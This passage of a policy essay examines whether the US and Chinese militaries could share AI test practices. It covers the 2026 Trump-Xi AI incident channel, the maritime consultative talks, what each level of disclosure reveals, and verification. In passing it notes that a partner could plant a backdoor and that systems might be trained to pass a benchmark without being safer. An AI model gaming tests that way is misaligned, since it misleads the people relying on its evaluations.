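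Trump and Xi adopted most of this at the White House a few days later. They agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese summary of the visit, separately lists a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government mentioned testing in the reported passages on AI.

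The two governments used different names for the subject. The American fact sheet refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and "SI incidents", because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese summary still uses "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter when something goes wrong, because most people would not call the image classifier in a patrol drone superintelligent, yet it could cause the kind of accident that worries the two militaries. Bessent uses "SI" for military AI in general, so the Americans may well mean to include the drone. A published definition of an incident would settle whether it is covered.

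Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures. They are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or shift the balance between the two, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. She draws on the Cold War to assess their prospects but warns that today's politics and technology pose new challenges.

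An exchange of test practices would bring engineers together before any accident, complementing the incident channel that officials would use afterwards. The September agreement to exchange views on risks is broad enough to include such meetings, but its breadth also lets either side avoid the subject indefinitely.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, before the next summit, Bessent came closer than any other senior official has to endorsing an exchange of test practices. He said he expected Washington and Beijing to tell each other which methods work best for testing advanced models ahead of release and for making sure that people stay in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American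 leadership.

Bessent was describing the tests that a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek runs on a general-purpose model, and he did not mention weapons. Some of those methods would carry over to military AI, especially the ones for finding rare failures. But a developer can't find out before release how well the model will work inside a military's command system. An exchange limited to advanced models would also leave out most missile seekers and drone classifiers, which are much smaller and more specialised.

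Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described a narrower agreement, under which neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. The broad version would involve a person each time a drone chose a target, while the narrow one would let a commander order an attack and leave the drones to pick targets. The Pentagon's existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't always mean that someone approves each shot, so the Pentagon could accept the narrow version more easily.

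The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's own remark, not as an agreement between the leaders, and does not mention military decisions. It does report one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. The Chinese government has therefore neither confirmed nor denied what Bessent described. Until it confirms the agreement in writing, Chinese officers have no new rule to follow and American testers have no shared standard of human control to test against.

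It is also unclear whether the AI exchange due by November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come, and that public statements did not reveal who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Neither he nor Xinhua mentioned testing or a separate session of officials afterwards.

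### The maritime talks as a model

While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, officers from the two militaries met in Shanghai for the annual session of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), the 1998 arrangement under which they discuss safety at sea and in the air. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reported that the officers reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for air and sea encounters over the year and discussed how to improve safety, but the article did not mention AI.

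Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren think that the AI dialogue should copy this arrangement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides get something practical or strategic out of it. Their proposed body would have four tasks:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
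- regularly sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

Testing isn't on the list, although it would fit under the second task, and a review after an accident would almost certainly have to cover it. Godek and Elmgren would include military and civilian technical officials in the subgroups. For military AI in the physical world, they would adapt channels that the defence departments already have, including the MMCA and the defence telephone link.

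The maritime record only partly supports them. The MMCA has lasted for 28 years despite the two countries' other disputes. But it did not prevent the collision of an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter in April 2001, and China cancelled its meetings in August 2022, when tension over Taiwan was high. They resumed in April 2024. A testing exchange run through the same channel would probably stop whenever the channel did. That would do less damage than losing a hotline, since engineers can resume their work later, but a military that fields new software every few months could change its methods considerably in twenty months.

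Nobody in the AI talks or the military talks has clear responsibility for how the two militaries test AI. Trade officials have led the AI talks, and the military talks have been about ships, aircraft and crisis calls. The planned memorandum on crisis communication could have assigned that responsibility. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the two sides were still negotiating the memorandum in mid-November and that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing them down.

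The officers in Shanghai exchanged ideas about topics for their 2027 working group. That group could discuss how each side tests uncrewed aircraft and boats before sending them near the other's ships. The topic would be narrow enough, and the group's members already know what a dangerous encounter looks like, though they would need to bring test engineers.

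## Can test practices be shared without revealing capabilities and weaknesses?

A military can describe its testing policy and general procedures without revealing much about its systems. Sharing test results and failure cases would reassure a rival more, but would also show the rival where a system fails.

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler think that exchanging views beforehand could help the United States and China tell accidents from intended uses of AI-enabled weapons. Their CNAS paper, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), raises the case of a collision between two uncrewed ships but doesn't work it through. Suppose an American autonomous patrol ship hits a Chinese one on a rainy night in the South China Sea. Washington says the American software mistook the Chinese ship's radar echo for rain, but Beijing suspects the Americans rammed it on purpose, perhaps to see how the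 PLA would respond. The US Navy might have made its explanation more believable by telling the PLA beforehand how it tests such ships, but each added detail would have revealed something about the ships' capabilities or weaknesses.

### What each level of disclosure would reveal

The navy could start by sharing its policy, for example that it tests every autonomous ship before deployment, retests after software updates, and gives a particular office the power to stop a programme. The PLA would learn almost nothing about the ship, and the Pentagon's guidebook has already made much of this public. The policy would also reassure the PLA only a little, because a general duty to test doesn't show that anyone tested the radar in rain. But after the collision, Chinese officials could at least ask whether that office had approved the software version on board.

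A test procedure is more informative. The navy might explain that its engineers run simulated encounters first, then trials at sea, and that they check whether heavy rain can hide another ship from the radar. The PLA would then know before any collision that American engineers took this failure seriously. It would also learn what other failures worry them. Every navy knows that rain can interfere with radar, but an unusual test against one type of jammer might point to a particular weakness. Test details can also reveal plans. The *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* call for realistic test conditions, so a test course that resembled the Taiwan Strait in winter would indicate where and when the navy expected to use the system.

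The PLA would learn from the pass criteria what level of safety the navy considers sufficient. Suppose the ship must stay at least 500 metres from other vessels. Chinese officials could judge the collision against that standard, but Chinese captains could also use it to force the ship off its patrol route by sending fishing boats towards it. A required detection range would be even more sensitive, because it would reveal the minimum performance of the ship's sensors. The navies could avoid some of these disclosures by testing against the international collision regulations, which are public and already specify which vessel gives way. No public rules for choosing targets are nearly as specific.

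Suppose the navy's results show 300 trial encounters without a failure. If the true failure rate per encounter is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The navy can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a ship that meets 1,000 other vessels a year could still fail about ten times. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the navy would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, most of them presumably in simulation.

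The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the encounters the ship will have at sea. Three hundred runs in calm daylight are weak evidence of how it will perform in rain at night. Chinese engineers would need the list of test conditions to interpret the result, and this list would show them the ship's operating envelope. If the navy had tested in waves of up to 2.5 metres, with no more than six vessels nearby and no jamming, a PLA planner could send ten boats and a jammer in rough weather. The ship might cope, but the planner would know which conditions it hadn't been tested in. The navy could reduce this risk by reporting only on ordinary peacetime encounters, which the PLA can watch anyway.

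Failure cases and their data would be the best evidence that an incident was an accident. If the navy had a recording from an earlier trial in which similar rain hid a similar ship, Beijing would have a good reason to believe there had been a malfunction, though it could also ask why the navy had deployed the ship. But the recording would show the PLA how to hide from the radar, and with enough data its engineers could build an imitation of the American model and search it for further failures. A military would probably release such material only after an accident and once it had fixed the fault, and even then other ships might have the same weakness.

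*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in civilian AI. They assessed four areas of safety work for four risks of cooperating: advancing dangerous capabilities generally, helping the rival in particular, exposing other secrets, and giving a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. They judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on protocols and verification research than on evaluations and shared infrastructure.

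Sharing protocols carries less risk than sharing evaluations, because protocols mostly contain common knowledge. Evaluations can require secret information, or techniques that improve a model's performance. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" helps a tester find the limits of its abilities, but it also makes the model better at many tasks. This difference in risk supports sharing policies and general procedures for military AI. The case for sharing a navy's detailed procedures is weaker, because Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could leave detailed best practices on national security out of their protocols.

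### Exposing weaknesses

Colin Kahl, who proposed exchanging test principles and processes but "not code", pointed out in his reply to Sisson that an outsider can hardly tell which drones or satellites contain AI. He argued that confidence-building may therefore require so much transparency that it creates vulnerabilities, or the fear of them, and one or both countries may refuse to take part. For example, the PLA couldn't tell from outside whether software or a distant operator had been steering the American ship, and the navy could prove which only by opening its control records.

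The meetings themselves also carry a risk of espionage. The anonymous American in the INHR talks, a former official, told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The former official didn't mind, because the Americans wanted to pass on information and an intelligence report would deliver it faster. That is a good answer for prepared statements but a weaker one for technical discussions, where an engineer may give something away by hesitating over a question. The navy could exchange written answers cleared by security officers, but it would lose some of the benefit of bringing engineers together.

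The United States can also use talks to collect information about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that AI talks show the United States where China is succeeding and failing. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, especially since the United States already publishes so much that it has less left to reveal. But it also gives PLA officers who read it a reason to disclose as little as possible.

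### Making the PLA's weapons better

Chinese experts have described testing as one of the PLA's problems, so American help could be valuable to it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of them, and defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote another 16. The experts complained about high testing costs and a lack of test standards, and some said China was developing uncrewed ships and submarines without robust standards. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others worried that data from exercises would not prepare AI systems for real combat.

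A sceptic could argue that the United States shouldn't help to solve the problems these complaints describe. The Chinese experts also feared that soldiers would use untrustworthy AI badly or not at all. If American advice made an autonomous ship reliable enough for PLA commanders to trust, the US Navy might have to fight a ship that would otherwise have stayed in port.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want the United States to deny China AI capability as broadly as possible. They compare AI governance to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, and note that some of the shared technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this comparison.) They argue against arms control and multilateral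 governance, not test exchanges, but technical advice could spread in the same way.

How much sharing would help the PLA depends on what the Americans shared. A discussion of principles might help it write standards, but wouldn't supply combat data, test ranges or money. The US Navy could also share only practices for testing functions that it wants Chinese ships to perform well, such as avoiding collisions, stopping on command and behaving safely when the radio link fails. An unreliable Chinese ship might help the United States in a war, but in peacetime it could hit an American destroyer. Some of the shared practices would still help the PLA improve combat functions, since a search program that finds rare collisions can be adapted to find rare errors in target recognition.

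Bresnick's study can't show how useful this help would be today. The articles are at least four years old, their authors may not have known about secret programmes, and censorship may have affected what they wrote. Bresnick makes no claim about the articles' influence on the PLA. He nevertheless favours bilateral discussions on standards for testing military AI, along with confidence-building measures.

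### Claims that nobody can check

Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by late November 2026, neither government had explained how the reported Shenzhen pledge to keep humans involved in military AI decisions would work. Claims about testing could be just as vague. Even a detailed claim would be hard to check, because a software update can change a ship's behaviour overnight. A foreign observer who watched a trial couldn't vouch for the software the ship used the next day.

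Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a strong objection to limits on AI, because a country that cheats can gain a capability its rival has given up. Exchanging test practices doesn't require either military to give up a weapon. But a country could still benefit from giving a false account of its testing if that persuaded the other side to accept a deliberate ramming as an accident.

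The two navies could check some claims by watching each other's ships. If the PLA says that its autonomous ships follow the collision regulations, American crews can compare that claim with the ships' behavior over hundreds of encounters. The navies could also hold demonstrations in which each ship avoids target boats on an agreed course while foreign officers watch. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues credit that experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. To limit what the visitors learn, the navies could borrow from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance aircraft to carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see.

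Cryptography could help show whether test records have been altered. Before deploying the ship, the navy could compute a digital fingerprint of each test record and give the PLA only the fingerprints, which reveal practically nothing about the contents. After the collision, it could release the record on rain, and Chinese engineers could compute the fingerprint again. A match would prove that nobody had rewritten the record since the navy handed over the fingerprint. It wouldn't prove that the original was honest or complete. Bucknall and colleagues see research on audits with verifiable results as a promising area for cooperation, but they call current methods for mathematically proving that complex autonomous agents are safe "severely underdeveloped".

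The two countries could also agree on a common test and keep their results secret. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published before the May 2026 summit, called for common benchmarks because Chinese foundation models, particularly DeepSeek's, showed a worrying tendency to escalate in national security settings. A common benchmark would give both militaries the same definition of success. But neither could be sure that the other had run it, and developers might train a system to pass the benchmark without making it safer at sea.

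### China's record on agreements

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI arms control agreement. In their view, the United States would follow the rules because its legal system enforces treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its members did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties, and argue that the less scrupulous side also learns more about the weapons involved. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also thought that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, but he still favoured a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*).

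These sceptics can cite a more recent example. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Stokes and Remler accept that China's poor compliance is "cause for vigilance", but reply that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without accepting limits on American capabilities.

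That reply is stronger for an agreement on test practices than for most others. The 2015 deal required China to give up a profitable activity that it could hide. A test exchange would require it only to share information, so the more likely problem is that the PLA would offer slogans, or documents that its testers don't follow. The US Navy could release one procedure at a time and wait for something comparable in return. If the PLA sent nothing useful, the navy could stop, having given away very little. This approach wouldn't protect the navy against a convincing forgery. After a collision, many Americans would also doubt a Chinese explanation, whatever documents the PLA had supplied.

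### Nuclear locks and laboratory exchanges

The United States has helped a rival with weapons safety before. In the early 1960s, it shared basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed such safeguards in a public speech. Both countries stood to gain from preventing an unauthorised explosion, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the warheads worked.

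The political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds on this case in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that a country can share a simple safety technology as a general idea, which the rival's engineers can develop themselves. With a complex technology, the rival also needs practical know-how, which engineers usually pass on by working together. This requires trust between the experts and may expose the weapon that the technology protects. Later locks were more complex and more closely tied to the warheads. When China asked for help with them in the 1990s, the United States refused, reportedly because it feared revealing too much about warhead design.

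Some AI test practices are like the early locks. An American officer can explain in a sentence why testers should check a ship's radar in rain, and Chinese engineers can then design their own trial. Finding rare failures in a learned model is more like the later locks, because it takes simulators, data and experience. If Ding is right, the practices safest to share will often be those the PLA could most easily have worked out for itself. Sharing them could still help after a collision, when Beijing would need to know what the Americans had tested rather than how to run the same tests.

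American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together for several years in the 1990s. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met counterparts from institutions including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify a ban on nuclear tests and how to guard and account for nuclear material. In Beijing in 1998, they jointly demonstrated equipment for protecting such material. None of this work required them to discuss warhead designs.

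In May 1999, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. China denied it, and several American scholars criticised the committee's evidence. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the same month damaged relations further. The scandal ended the exchanges, even though the committee's main charge was espionage, not that methods for guarding nuclear material had helped China build warheads. That September, Congress passed the restrictions on contacts with the PLA that still apply.

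An exchange on AI testing could end the same way, even if it leaked nothing. The US Navy would need to record every document and answer it gave the PLA, so that after the next spying scandal it could show Congress what the Chinese had learned.
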